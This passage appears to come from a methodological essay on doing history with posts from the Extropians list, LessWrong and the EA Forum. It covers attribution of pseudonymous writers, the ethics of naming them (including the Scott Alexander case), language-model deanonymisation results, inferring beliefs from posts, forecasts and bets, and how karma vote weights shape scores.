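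Finney probably wrote this message, so its guess that others had kept partial archives probably doesn't count as separate evidence from his 1996 remark about his own archives. He may have had his own files in mind when he made the guess.

His proposal was a mailing list that would give everyone a pseudonym automatically. The server would join a fixed secret to each sender's email address and run the result through a hash function called MD5:

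$$\text{pseudonym} = \mathrm{MD5}(\text{secret} \,\|\, \text{address})$$

The same address would always produce the same pseudonym, so subscribers could still get to know one another. Finney wanted deniability rather than high security. A historian of such a list could have mistaken someone who changed address for two people, or a couple who shared an address for one person. Anyone who later got hold of the secret could have run every known address through the formula and identified most of the subscribers. Atkins thought that people who were serious about deniability could set up their own pseudonyms and use them on other lists too. They wouldn't have to trust the server, but each extra list would give readers more posts to connect.

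Attributions can rest on four kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The author says that both names are theirs | Usually enough, especially if they say so from both accounts | Jokes and impersonation |
| The same signature, address or cryptographic key appears on several messages | That the messages probably share a source | Forged headers and shared accounts |
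| Someone else reports who the author is | Depends on how that person knew | Guesses, grudges and repeated errors |
| The style or opinions are similar | Only a lead to follow up | Imitation, and groups that share a vocabulary |

Even a writer's own statement about their identity needs to be read in context. In May 2000 a "new" subscriber called Bryan Moss announced that he had no connection with an earlier Bryan Moss in the archives, so no employer, government or relative could now use the earlier posts against him. He added that he might sometimes confuse himself with the other man. Yudkowsky welcomed him, "assuming that this isn't a sophisticated joke", which it almost certainly was. That December, in a thread marked as humour, a message quoted by Emlyn O'Regan listed three subscribers who now claimed to be Eliezer Yudkowsky.

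A typed "Hal" is easy to fake. Wetterau compared an email without a digital signature to an unsigned typed postcard. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature with it, so signatures can show that several messages came from the same keyholder. They don't reveal the keyholder's legal name unless someone has reliably connected the key to a person. Wetterau also predicted software that would imitate a subscriber's vocabulary and typical word sequences, so that people with a grudge could post in that person's name. Language models can now do this easily, so similar style is weaker evidence of authorship for a newly discovered text than for one already archived in 2000.

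Another subscriber, Spike Jones, went further and wrote that anyone could insert a message into the archives under any name and with a false early date, so nobody should have to answer for old posts. Anders Sandberg replied that this was logical but "completely worthless in a rhetorical setting". The argument is of little use to historians either, because the possibility of forgery is no evidence that someone forged a particular message, and a forger would also have had to fake the replies that quote it.

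### Scott Alexander and the New York Times

The best-known dispute over a pseudonym in these circles concerned Scott Alexander, whose identity was already partly public. In June 2020 he explained why he had deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex (Alexander, 2020). A technology reporter at the New York Times was preparing an article about the blog, including its following in the technology industry and its early attention to the coronavirus. Alexander expected the article to be mostly positive, but the reporter had discovered his full name and intended to print it. Alexander wrote under his real first and middle names and had tried to keep his surname secret, though he admitted that he hadn't "always done great at this".

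The Washington Free Beacon identified the reporter at the time as Cade Metz. Keys (2020), in *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow*, summarised Alexander's account, in which the reporter dismissed his safety concerns and said he had no choice in the matter. Alexander removed the blog hoping that the Times would have nothing left to write about.

Scott Alexander argued that because he was a psychiatrist, patients who searched for him would find his opinions on politics and much else. He also feared for the people close to him. 4 gravitons' *Pseudonymity Matters. I Stand With Slate Star Codex* (2020) accepted this and added that writing under a pseudonym made him a better blogger. Supporters started a petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, whose early signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham. It asked the Times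 to leave out his real name, not to drop the article. Aaronson, in *A grand anticlimax*, puts the total at 8,000 signatures, including his own.

The Times wouldn't discuss an unpublished article, but said that when it reports on influential people it aims to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can. That is a reasonable general rule, since letting subjects choose what to leave out would serve readers badly, but it is less clear why readers needed the surname to understand this blog. The Times's better argument was that a determined reader could already find it. But a name printed in the Times would be near the top of any search, where a patient could find it with little effort.

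Alexander resigned from his clinic and started his own practice. In January 2021 he began a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his full name, Scott Siskind. The Times published Metz's article on 13 February, using that name. The same day, Siskind objected that the article misrepresented his views, but his surname was no longer at issue.

Historians can now connect Scott Alexander with Scott Siskind without exposing anything, because he made the connection himself. They should still cite posts from before 2021 under "Scott Alexander", the name readers knew, with a note if the link matters. A writer who left his surname out of an article in 2020 may have known it and been respecting his request. His disclosure is a poor precedent for naming other people, because he made it under pressure, after months spent rearranging his work. Someone with less money or fewer readers might not have been able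 to do the same.

### Credit, disguise and the need to cite

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an academic society, issued ethical guidelines in 2002, 2012 and, most recently, 2019, according to its *Ethics* page. The society asks researchers to judge each case by its context instead of following a fixed rule about public and private text. In the 2012 version, it adds that researchers have a greater duty to protect more vulnerable authors. On AoIR's mailing list, Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, suggested that researchers ask who benefits from printing someone's username. If the person named isn't the main beneficiary, the researcher has more work to do.

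Hiding a person's name can also be unfair to them. In *When Should We Use Real Names in Published Accounts of Internet Research?*, Bruckman, Luther and Fiesler (2016) describe Luis Castanon, who started a new form of collaborative animation on the site Newgrounds. They argue that disguising him would have been unethical because it would have denied him credit for his work. Of the 17 participants in that study, 16 chose to appear under their real names. Bruckman and her colleagues treat a lasting pseudonym much like a real name, because it carries a reputation and people can often trace it.

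They also won't name someone in an account that might embarrass that person, even if that person asks to be named. For children, they require permission from both child and parent, because an idea that seems great at 12 may look unwise ten years later. Yudkowsky's worry about posts from the age of fourteen illustrates this. They show people a draft where they can, but assess the response as critically as any other source.

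Researchers can choose among several degrees of disguise between full naming and full concealment. Bruckman's *Ethical Guidelines for Research Online* describes a "light disguise," in which a researcher names the group, changes pseudonyms and leaves out harmful details, but may still quote word for word. An outsider could probably identify the people with a little investigation.

Markham (2012), in *Fabrication as Ethical Practice*, thinks this isn't enough for sensitive subjects, because anyone can search for a quoted sentence. Two of her colleagues had studied young people who blogged about risky or illegal behaviour, and wrote composite entries that represented the blogs without copying from them. A publisher told the researchers to use accurate data or withdraw the paper, and they withdrew it. Markham defends such composites if the researcher knows the material well and explains how the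 composites were made. She accepts that they can hide variation or make people seem more consistent than they were. Composites also can't conceal someone's identity from colleagues who already know the people involved.

Rewording a quotation can also fail to hide its source. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tried to find the sources of 22 research reports about Reddit. In 19 of them, the researchers said they had done more to disguise quotations than remove names. He concluded that disguise works only if researchers do it carefully and then test it. The minimum test is to search for the altered sentence and see whether the original comes up.

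Bruckman and Markham write mostly about different kinds of people, but a historian can meet both in one thread. If the claim is that Finney proposed a pseudonymous list in June 2000, the historian has to give his name, his words and the date so that others can check it. A composite would be useless here, and would add an invented text to a record that already contains bad copies. If the claim is that subscribers often discussed taking unapproved drugs, a paraphrase and a count are enough, and readers don't need to know who the subscribers were. The historian can keep the exact references in a private file and let an editor or reviewer check them. Historians should never put altered words in quotation marks without clearly stating that they are altered.

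### Identification by language models

Removing a username now protects people less than it did when Bruckman and Markham wrote. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether large language models could identify people from what they had written under pseudonyms. To be able to check the answers, the researchers mostly chose people who had linked their accounts to their real names, and removed those links before the test.

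| Test | Correctly identified | Share of the model's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with web search | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users, with web search | 25% to 52% | 72% to 90% |
| 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews, with web search | 27% (9 people) | 82% |
| Hacker News users matched to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles | 45.1% | 99% |
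| Reddit users matched across film forums | 2.8% | 99% |

An older method that didn't use language models scored 0.1% and 0% on the last two tests. The answers for the scientists are less certain because the researchers had to judge them by hand.

The Hacker News results probably overstate the danger to an average user, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile may never have cared much about anonymity. But models have improved since February 2026, and the tests with web search already cost only $1 to $4 per person. Trying to identify all of the roughly 2,000 people who posted to the Extropians list would cost at most about $8,000. Pseudonymous writers had relied on skilled investigators rarely spending hours on them.

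These figures don't make a model's answer good evidence for an attribution. In most of the matching tests, every writer had a true match among the candidates, which a historian can't assume. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of writers are among the candidates, that the model correctly names a share $r$ of those, and that it wrongly names somebody for a share $f$ of the rest. Ignoring wrong answers about writers who are among the candidates, the proportion of its answers that are right is

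$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If $r$ is 45%, $f$ is 1% and only one writer in a hundred is among the candidates, about 31% of the answers are right. The value of $f$ is an assumption, but the example shows that a method that looks nearly perfect in a test could still give the wrong name in most of its answers. A match of this kind belongs at the bottom of the scale, with similarity of style.

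Paraphrasing a sentence stops a search engine from finding it, but the models worked from details such as a person's job, interests and history. A historian who gathers a pseudonymous writer's scattered remarks into a biography therefore makes that writer much easier to identify, even if every quotation is reworded. It is safer to quote a single relevant remark and leave out the writer's city, employer and illness. Historians also shouldn't try to identify a writer out of curiosity, since a name in their notes can leak. For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues avoided testing truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts.

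### Deciding whether to print a name

A historian who has worked out who wrote something can decide what to print in this order:

1. Establish the need. If the argument works with the name on the post, use that name and stop. If it works without any name, consider a paraphrase.
2. Find out who has already disclosed the link. An open statement by the author, still standing, usually settles the matter. A leak, a stranger's guess or a model's answer doesn't count as disclosure.
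3. Consider the harm of printing it now, including to the author's work, family and safety. Give extra weight to anyone who was a child at the time or who wrote under a promise of privacy.
4. Weigh that harm against the author's public role. Someone who ran an institute or directed grants has more to answer for than someone who posted on weekends, but only for posts that bear on that role.
5. If the decision is still close, ask the author. If they can't be found, keep the pseudonym, because a later edition can add a name but can't take one back.

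Finney's message easily passes the procedure because he signed it, he had a public part in the list's history, and the argument about the lost archives needs his name. Lamar's two list names can also be printed, because she announced the change to the list and it affects a count of authors. In June 2020 Scott Alexander had an obvious public role, but he had asked for his surname to stay private, the harm was specific, and a history of his ideas didn't need it. Under the procedure, his surname would have been left out at that time, though it can be printed now.

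A harder case would be a subscriber who wrote in 1997, under a nickname, about taking illegal drugs to improve their memory, and who now holds a senior job in AI policy. The job is a public role, but the message has little to do with it. A historian writing about the list's interest in such drugs can describe the message without giving the nickname or the exact date, and without mentioning the policy career.

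## Inferring what writers believed from informal posts

In the autumn of 1997 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the singularity would most probably come in 2008. He reasoned that the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995, so it was getting one year earlier with every year that passed. If that continued, the forecast would meet the calendar in the year $Y$ for which

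$$2020 - (Y - 1995) = Y$$

He calculated 2007.5 and rounded it up. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* he called this his "oddest calculating method yet" and found it "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta". Finney replied that the singularity always seemed to stay 20 to 30 years away.

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date, and in 2001 his institute's best guess was 2008 or 2010. If he was serious about the 1997 date, his forecast became twelve years later and then moved earlier again, all within four years. That is possible for someone of his age, but he was more likely playing with an argument he enjoyed. A table of his forecasts that lists the 1997 date beside the 2001 one should include a note about this doubt.

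### From "she posted it" to "she believed it"

To get from a post to a belief, a historian has to assume five things about the writer:

1. She meant the words in the sense the historian gives them.
2. She was asserting the claim and not just trying it out.
3. She was sincere.
4. She was as confident as the wording suggests.
5. She still held the view at the time the historian is writing about.

Even if each of the five assumptions has a 95% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only about 77%.

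| What the writer may have been doing | Signs to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joking | A date such as 1 April, or an absurd method | Bryan Moss denying that he was the earlier Bryan Moss |
| Role-playing | Rules or a scenario agreed beforehand | Yudkowsky arguing as an AI that wants to get out |
| Playing devil's advocate | An objection that the writer then answers | The questioner's lines in Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022 |
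| Brainstorming | "What if", and no later mention of the idea | The 2008 date from 1997 |
| Persuading | Readers whose money or work the writer wants | A founder's forecast to investors |
| Showing loyalty | A shared employer or friendship | An employee defending their institute |
| Stating a view she later dropped | Notices and retractions | Yudkowsky's view in 2001 that a superintelligence would probably be ethical |

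A post written to persuade or out of loyalty may be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of what the writer believed because she might have written the same thing without believing it. Suppose an employee would defend her institute's forecast 90% of the time if she believed it and 60% of the time if she didn't. Her post then raises a historian's confidence that she believed it from 50% to only 60%. If a hostile critic would concede the same point 90% of the time when convinced and 10% of the time otherwise, the concession raises the historian's confidence that the critic was convinced from 50% to 90%.

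### What a writer was doing in a reply

The historian of political thought Quentin Skinner separates what a text means from what its author was doing in writing it. *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts* (Skinner 2002) gives the example of a policeman who tells a skater, "The ice over there is very thin." Anyone who knows English understands the sentence, but to understand the episode they must also recognize that the policeman was warning the skater. Whether he frightened, persuaded or annoyed the skater is a separate matter.

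A writer using irony can clearly state a view they don't hold. In *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, Daniel Defoe urged the authorities to suppress religious dissenters and preferably execute them, but he was ridiculing the intolerance of people who might seriously propose this.

Skinner works out what an author was doing by looking at the argument the author was joining. When Machiavelli wrote that mercenary armies undermine liberty, he was endorsing or conceding a common view if most writers of his time agreed, and correcting them if they didn't. Skinner cites David Wootton, who compares reading without this context to hearing only one side of a criminal trial.

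Replies in a thread are well suited to inferring what a writer believed, because the forum records which comment each one answers. "Fine, human-level AI by 2030" may be a forecast if it answers a question about dates, but if it answers "Suppose it arrives by 2030, would your plan still work?", the writer is only granting a premise. Later replies show how other people understood the writer and whether she corrected them.

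But knowing what someone was doing in a post doesn't establish what they believed. The philosopher Martin Hollis objected that Skinner's method can show that an intention fits what an author wrote, but not that the author had it. Skinner suggests three checks: whether the author had the beliefs that the intention requires, whether they had a motive, and whether their other statements fit. The last check assumes that people are fairly consistent, which is risky for someone who was thinking aloud.

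### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post under the title "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making advanced AI pursue what people intend. Since survival was unattainable, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He then gave dignity a unit, the logarithm of the odds of survival. If $p$ is the probability of survival, the amount of dignity in bits is

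$$D = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Yudkowsky described a project that doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" as adding one bit. Doubling a tiny probability does add almost exactly one bit, but doubling zero adds nothing, so he can't have meant exactly zero. If he was rounding to whole percentages, the chance of survival before doubling was below 0.25% and the chance of doom was above 99.75%. But he may have been exaggerating for effect.

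An April 1 date is an obvious reason to suspect that a post is a joke. LessWrong's "April Fool's" tag is weaker evidence of the author's intent, because other users can add it too. A historian would need to know who added the tag and when.

Near the end of the post, an imagined reader asks Yudkowsky whether it is all an April Fool's joke. He answers, "Why, of course!", and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters became that desperate. Just before this, he had written that one should give people who might panic "an easy line of retreat". He had also argued against lying to keep people calm, and said he might as well speak plainly. The answer makes most sense as that retreat, offered to readers who couldn't bear the rest. Yudkowsky thus did roughly the reverse of Defoe, who had presented a joke as a serious proposal. Someone who quoted only the answer could conclude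 that Yudkowsky didn't mean the post.

His other statements support this reading. In a discussion published in November 2021, he had already called the situation "incredibly grim" and recommended "trying to die with more dignity". In a list of dangers published in June 2022, he wrote that he wasn't claiming alignment was impossible if people had 100 years and unlimited retries. He was pessimistic about solving it in the time available, when the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again.

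The best evidence is a comment by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. He checked it with Yudkowsky and with Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, and both endorsed it. Bensinger wrote that, as far as he knew, the only jokes in the post were the title and the answer about April Fool's Day, and that the rest honestly expressed Yudkowsky's views. He added that phrases such as "0% probability" weren't strictly literal.

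Bensinger also clarified that MIRI's research leaders were mostly very pessimistic but didn't require staff to agree, and that the institute hadn't given up on reducing the risk. A historian who took the title at face value would attribute one man's outlook to the whole organisation.

Some readers complained that they still couldn't tell whether the post was a joke. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, treated its claims as sincere but argued against the attitude it proposed, which he found demotivating.

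MIRI's later conduct is better evidence of what the writer believed than readers' reactions are. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) reported in its April newsletter that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time, and that its new top priority was public communication and policy. MIRI was founded to do technical work, and it had little reason to make that change if the pessimism in the earlier post was only a joke.

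The post is strong evidence that in April 2022 Yudkowsky thought AI would very probably kill everyone, but it doesn't reliably show the exact probability he assigned.

### Second-hand probabilities

In a 2022 comment on Garfinkel's post about deferring to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at something like 99.99%. Others then offered different figures.

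| Figure | Who offered it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | Rohin Shah | Reports he had heard from other people |
| Less than 99.99% | Rob Bensinger | A colleague's guess |
| About 95% | Another participant | A guess, adjusting for how Yudkowsky used such figures |
| 96% to 98% | A commenter | Anonymous answers to a survey from the previous year |

Richard Ngo had argued that the exact probabilities given by the people one defers to rarely change a decision much. To show how much such estimates could matter, Shah replied that if doom from AI is 99.99% likely, preventing a catastrophic pandemic matters in only one possible future in 10,000. When Ngo questioned another figure in Shah's argument, Shah said that he had heard the numbers second-hand, and that people might have misspoken, misremembered or lied. He also suggested that Yudkowsky might have been excluding "miracles".

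The participant who guessed 95% gave the same explanation. By a miracle, Yudkowsky meant a surprise that proved his picture of the problem wrong in a helpful way. If $m$ is the chance of such a surprise and $q$ is the chance of doom even then, his overall estimate would be

$$P(\text{doom}) = 0.9999\,(1-m) + qm$$

With $m$ at 10% and $q$ at 50%, the total is about 95%. These values are only illustrative, but they show how 99.99% and 95% could both describe the same man's views. Which figure is used matters for Shah's example, because at 95% preventing the pandemic would matter in one future in 20.

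A resemblance in style isn't enough to attribute the survey figure to Yudkowsky. The commenter thought one respondent sounded like him, and remembered that this person had answered 98% and 96% to two different questions. But the survey was anonymous, and Bensinger, who had run it, said he didn't know who had written the response. Only five people identified themselves as MIRI researchers, and their answers to one of the questions were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. So "96% to 98%" could describe one person's answers to two questions or two people's answers to one.

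Even someone who was there can misremember what happened. In January 2026 a commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser looked up some of their old Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger, found that they had misremembered important details, and told readers to treat their recollections as unreliable.

This exchange supports the claim that in 2022 people familiar with Yudkowsky's work put his estimate of the probability of doom anywhere from about 95% to 99.99%. A historian would need a dated statement from Yudkowsky himself, with its conditions, to write that he believed doom was 99.99% likely.

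### The Extropians' forecasts of 1995

Dated forecasts avoid some of these difficulties. In 1995 seven Extropians, including Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, gave their best estimates of when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite human lifespans and machines that would eat asteroids and reproduce. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced a retrospective that graded the forecasts.

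Neither technology exists in 2026, so any estimate that gave an earlier year was too early. A single date doesn't show how bad the forecast was, because it doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. Someone who thought the technology as likely as not to arrive by 2020 gave even odds that it would come later, but someone who was 95% sure it would arrive by 2020 made a serious mistake.

This also rules out the Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For an event that didn't happen, a 50% forecast scores 0.25 and a 95% forecast scores about 0.90. A grader who has only a date must invent the probability, and so largely determines the score. Spicer concludes in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that Brier scores are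 inappropriate for forecasts taken from old texts, though a grader's own judgement of accuracy can still be informative.

Graders' judgements vary too. Cold Takes describes a project by the research group Arb to score the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein on forecasts in their non-fiction. Most of the forecasts had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of that writer's other forecasts. Arb judged 23 of Asimov's forecasts correct and 29 incorrect, and 13 of Heinlein's correct and 41 incorrect. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, applied a stricter standard to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and judged him right only 7% of the time. Historians who cite such scores should therefore name the grader and give the grading rules.

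The seven forecasters' errors aren't independent. Several of the technologies depended on the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had proposed, so if it came late, most of the forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

The 1995 forecasts are better evidence of belief than the 2008 date given in 1997, because the writers knew readers would take them as forecasts. But "Dynamic Optimism" was one of the Extropian Principles, and a very late date might have seemed disloyal. At least one member had private doubts. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, Giulio Prisco recalls that he loved the list's optimism but used to find its timelines unrealistic, although recent progress in AI has made him more hopeful. His old posts may show whether he doubted the timelines then.

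### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg's forecasts are unusually useful because he repeated them for years and gave more than a single date. He wrote on his blog that he had kept roughly the same forecast for human-level AI since 1999. His own word is the only evidence for the first ten years, but others recorded his forecasts from 2009 onwards. Al Fin (2009) reported his forecast that December in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. JD Supra's *Shane Legg's Vision* summarises a 2023 interview, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises a later one.

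| Date | Where he gave it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | His blog | Around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011 | An interview on LessWrong | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | His blog | A log-normal distribution with mode 2025 and mean 2028 |
| 2023 | An interview with Dwarkesh Patel | 50% by 2028 |
| About 2025 | An interview with Hannah Fry | 50% for "minimal AGI" by 2028, and full AGI three to six years later |

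Al Fin's "2025 to 2028" runs together two features of one distribution, its most likely year and its average. In a log-normal distribution, the average is later than the most likely year because there is a long tail of late dates. If $\sigma$ measures the spread,

$$\ln\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}} = \frac{3}{2}\sigma^2$$

Counting from the end of 2011, the mean of Legg's distribution is 16 years away and the mode 13, so $\sigma$ is about 0.37. The halfway point then falls in about 2027, which fits the "50% by 2028" of the interviews. But on this curve there is less than a 1% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2050, and in the 2011 interview he gave 10%. Legg evidently had a much firmer view of the middle of the distribution than of the tail. A historian can rely on 2028 as his median estimate but shouldn't build an argument on the 2050 figure.

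AGIRecord, a site that tracks failed forecasts, has a page (*legg-2011*) that lists Legg as having predicted human-level AI for 2018. But that year was in the early tail of his forecast, and he gave only a 10% chance of human-level AI by then. The page also includes a quotation that isn't among Legg's answers in the interview it cites.

He may also have changed what he was forecasting. Before 2012 he wrote about "roughly human level" AI, and admitted in the interview that "human level" was vague. When he spoke to Fry, he was predicting minimal AGI by 2028, which The Decoder describes as an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, in about 2031 to 2034. His forecast is now several years later if he originally meant something like full AGI, but hasn't changed if he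 meant minimal AGI.

At the end of 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learnt. When the eight years were up, a LessWrong reader knew of rudimentary learnt versions of each ability but no single system that combined them. Others later suggested that DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, fit the description, which would mean the date he predicted was about three years too early. This prediction is a better test of his judgement than the main one, because he described what the system would be able to do.

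Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so his later forecasts could also have helped attract investors and staff. He made the 2009 forecast before the company existed, so he is unlikely to have chosen 2028 for its benefit.

### Ranking evidence by what it cost

People are less likely to pay for a belief they don't hold than to type one. A historian can therefore start with this ranking, from strongest to weakest:

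1. Bets, career choices and money given or invested.
2. Dated forecasts under a name the writer intends to keep.
3. Passing remarks.

On this ranking, MIRI's 2024 change of priorities counts for more than Yudkowsky's post, and Legg's repeated forecast counts for more than a joke in a thread. The date of 1997 given in 2008 is near the bottom.

Bets seem to be the best evidence of what writers believed, because both sides have to agree on what would settle them. *Getting Better Part 2* (More, 2021) discusses a bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing scarcity, and the economist Julian Simon, who didn't. They bet on the prices of five metals over the 1980s, and Ehrlich lost. The bet is good evidence that Ehrlich expected metal prices to rise. It is weaker evidence about his wider fears of overpopulation, since he could have been wrong about metal prices and still been right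 about famine.

A bet on the end of the world needs unusual terms, because nobody can collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. This looks like proof that he thought doom by then more likely than not. But if he could earn 5% a year above inflation, $100 would grow to about $189 in 13 years, and the bet would pay on average once he put the chance of doom above

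$$1 - \frac{189}{200} \approx 5.5\%$$

Someone who thought the risk was 10% could have made the same bet, and so could someone who was almost certain of doom. The bettor might also have taken it for fun.

A career is a much larger commitment than $100, but people choose careers for many reasons at once. Someone may spend their life on a risk they put at 2% because so much is at stake, or stay in a job they no longer believe in because their friends work there. A large commitment shows that someone cared, but historians often need the person's own words to learn what they thought. Yudkowsky founded his institute while he still expected superintelligence to be good, so a historian who treated that decision as evidence that he feared AI would conclude the opposite of what he believed.

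How much a bet or remark puts at risk also depends on who makes it. A $1,000 bet is a bigger risk for a student than for a rich investor. A remark that takes ten seconds to write can damage the reputation of someone who runs an institute. People may also take such risks in public because they want others to notice.

The best reason to trust passing remarks is that people often make them without thinking about their audience. Subscribers to the private Extropians list may have been franker there than in any published forecast. An offhand remark that goes against the writer's interests, such as an employee's doubt about the employer's plan, can be better evidence than a carefully prepared prediction. So a historian can use the ranking to decide what to look for first, but still has to ask why each person acted or wrote.

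### Frequent posters and the rest of the community

Even firm evidence of what one writer believed doesn't show what a community believed. The seven forecasters of 1995 belonged to a movement whose magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*. Someone evidently thought those seven were worth asking, so they weren't a random sample.

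Counting messages instead of writers gives more weight to the views of frequent posters. Suppose a list has 2,000 writers, and 100 of them write 80% of the messages. If 90% of those 100 expect the singularity by 2030 but only 20% of the others do, then 23.5% of all the writers expect it, but they write about 76% of the messages. Neither figure includes subscribers who never posted.

The best-known members also disagree with one another. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a recent online debate about AI between Yudkowsky, More, Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, all once active among the Extropians. There, More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, which might save everyone now alive from dying of ageing. Someone who read only Yudkowsky could conclude that Extropians think the opposite.

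Surveys help because they put the same question to everyone, including people who never post. They also show how many people disagree, which a post's score doesn't, since readers sometimes vote for posts they think are wrong. But the people who answer may not be typical. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a survey of experts at a 2009 conference on general AI as probably biased towards early dates, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it. When some respondents asked what "Turing test" meant, the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation instead of a five-minute one, so respondents who didn't ask may have had a different test in mind.

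Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers used the same wording in 2016 and 2022, which makes them easier to compare. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives response rates of 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Only 45 of the 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the results could shift because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind. The low response rates also leave a lot of room for error. If half of the 17% who responded held a view, the share among everyone Grace asked could in principle be anywhere from 8.5% to 91.5%. The true share is probably nearer the middle, but that assumes the people who ignored the survey resembled those who answered it.

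A historian can no longer survey the Extropians list as it was in 1998, but can sample the people who posted rather than their messages. The historian could draw 200 names at random from everyone who posted that year, read everything each person wrote about AI, and sort them into those who expected human-level AI within 30 years, those who didn't, those whose view is unclear, and those who never mentioned the subject. If 150 of the 200 never mentioned it, the historian should report that number first.

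## Reading votes and comments as evidence of reception

Most people who read a forum never write on it, but many of them vote, so a post's karma may be the only trace of their opinions. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, some users' votes are worth several times as much as others', so karma doesn't show how many people liked a post.

### How the forums calculate a score

On both forums, a user can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. If $w_i$ is the weight of vote $i$, and $d_i$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, the score is

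$$S = \sum_i d_i w_i$$

A normal vote has a weight of 1, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma from other people's votes on their writing. The table shows the weights of strong votes, as listed in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists the same weights.

| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
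| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The highest vote weights are rare. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* lists the EA Forum's leading users as of about 2022, and the top user had 16,729 karma, enough for a strong vote of 9.

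Posts and comments automatically start with an upvote from their author. LessWrong changed this vote from strong to normal for comments in *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), but kept it strong for posts. The EA Forum was also giving posts a strong upvote from their author in January 2023. Strong votes count for more when the voter has more karma, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9, while a newcomer's post starts at 1. Some authors remove this vote.

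Suppose two posts each have a score of 48. A newcomer wrote the first, and 47 readers with little karma gave it normal upvotes:

$$1 + 47 \times 1 = 48$$

Someone with 5,000 karma wrote the second, and five readers with about the same karma gave it strong upvotes:

$$8 + 5 \times 8 = 48$$

So 47 readers upvoted one post and five upvoted the other. A third post could reach a score of 48 with 100 normal upvotes and 52 normal downvotes. The forums also show the number of votes, which would be 48, 6 and 152 for these three posts, so a historian should always record that number with the score.

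LessWrong's developers wanted the site's biggest contributors to have more influence over it. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that giving such users more voting power encourages groupthink on the EA Forum, because the most active users are the most likely to share the group's beliefs already. Its author had written fewer than a dozen posts and already had a strong vote worth 5. In *Poll*, an April 2025 debate about vote weights, one user thought the gap between a newcomer's 2 and an established user's 8 was too wide. These weights make a score a better guide to what established members liked than to what the average reader liked.

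### Votes on agreement

A single vote can't show whether a reader agreed with a comment or just thought it was worth reading. LessWrong tested a separate agreement vote in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022) and announced it for all new comment threads on 24 June 2022. The EA Forum followed about two months later. Agreement votes don't change anyone's karma or the order of comments, and neither forum introduced them for posts.

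A comment from 2021 with a high score may therefore have been popular for either reason. Later comments are only somewhat easier to interpret. In October 2022, *What is the most pressing feature to add to the forum?* (Young 2022) asked EA Forum users to give karma to features the community should want and agreement votes to those they wanted themselves. Young gave up on the trial because the two kinds of vote were "basically entirely correlated". He gave no figures, and people may well want for themselves what they think the community should want.

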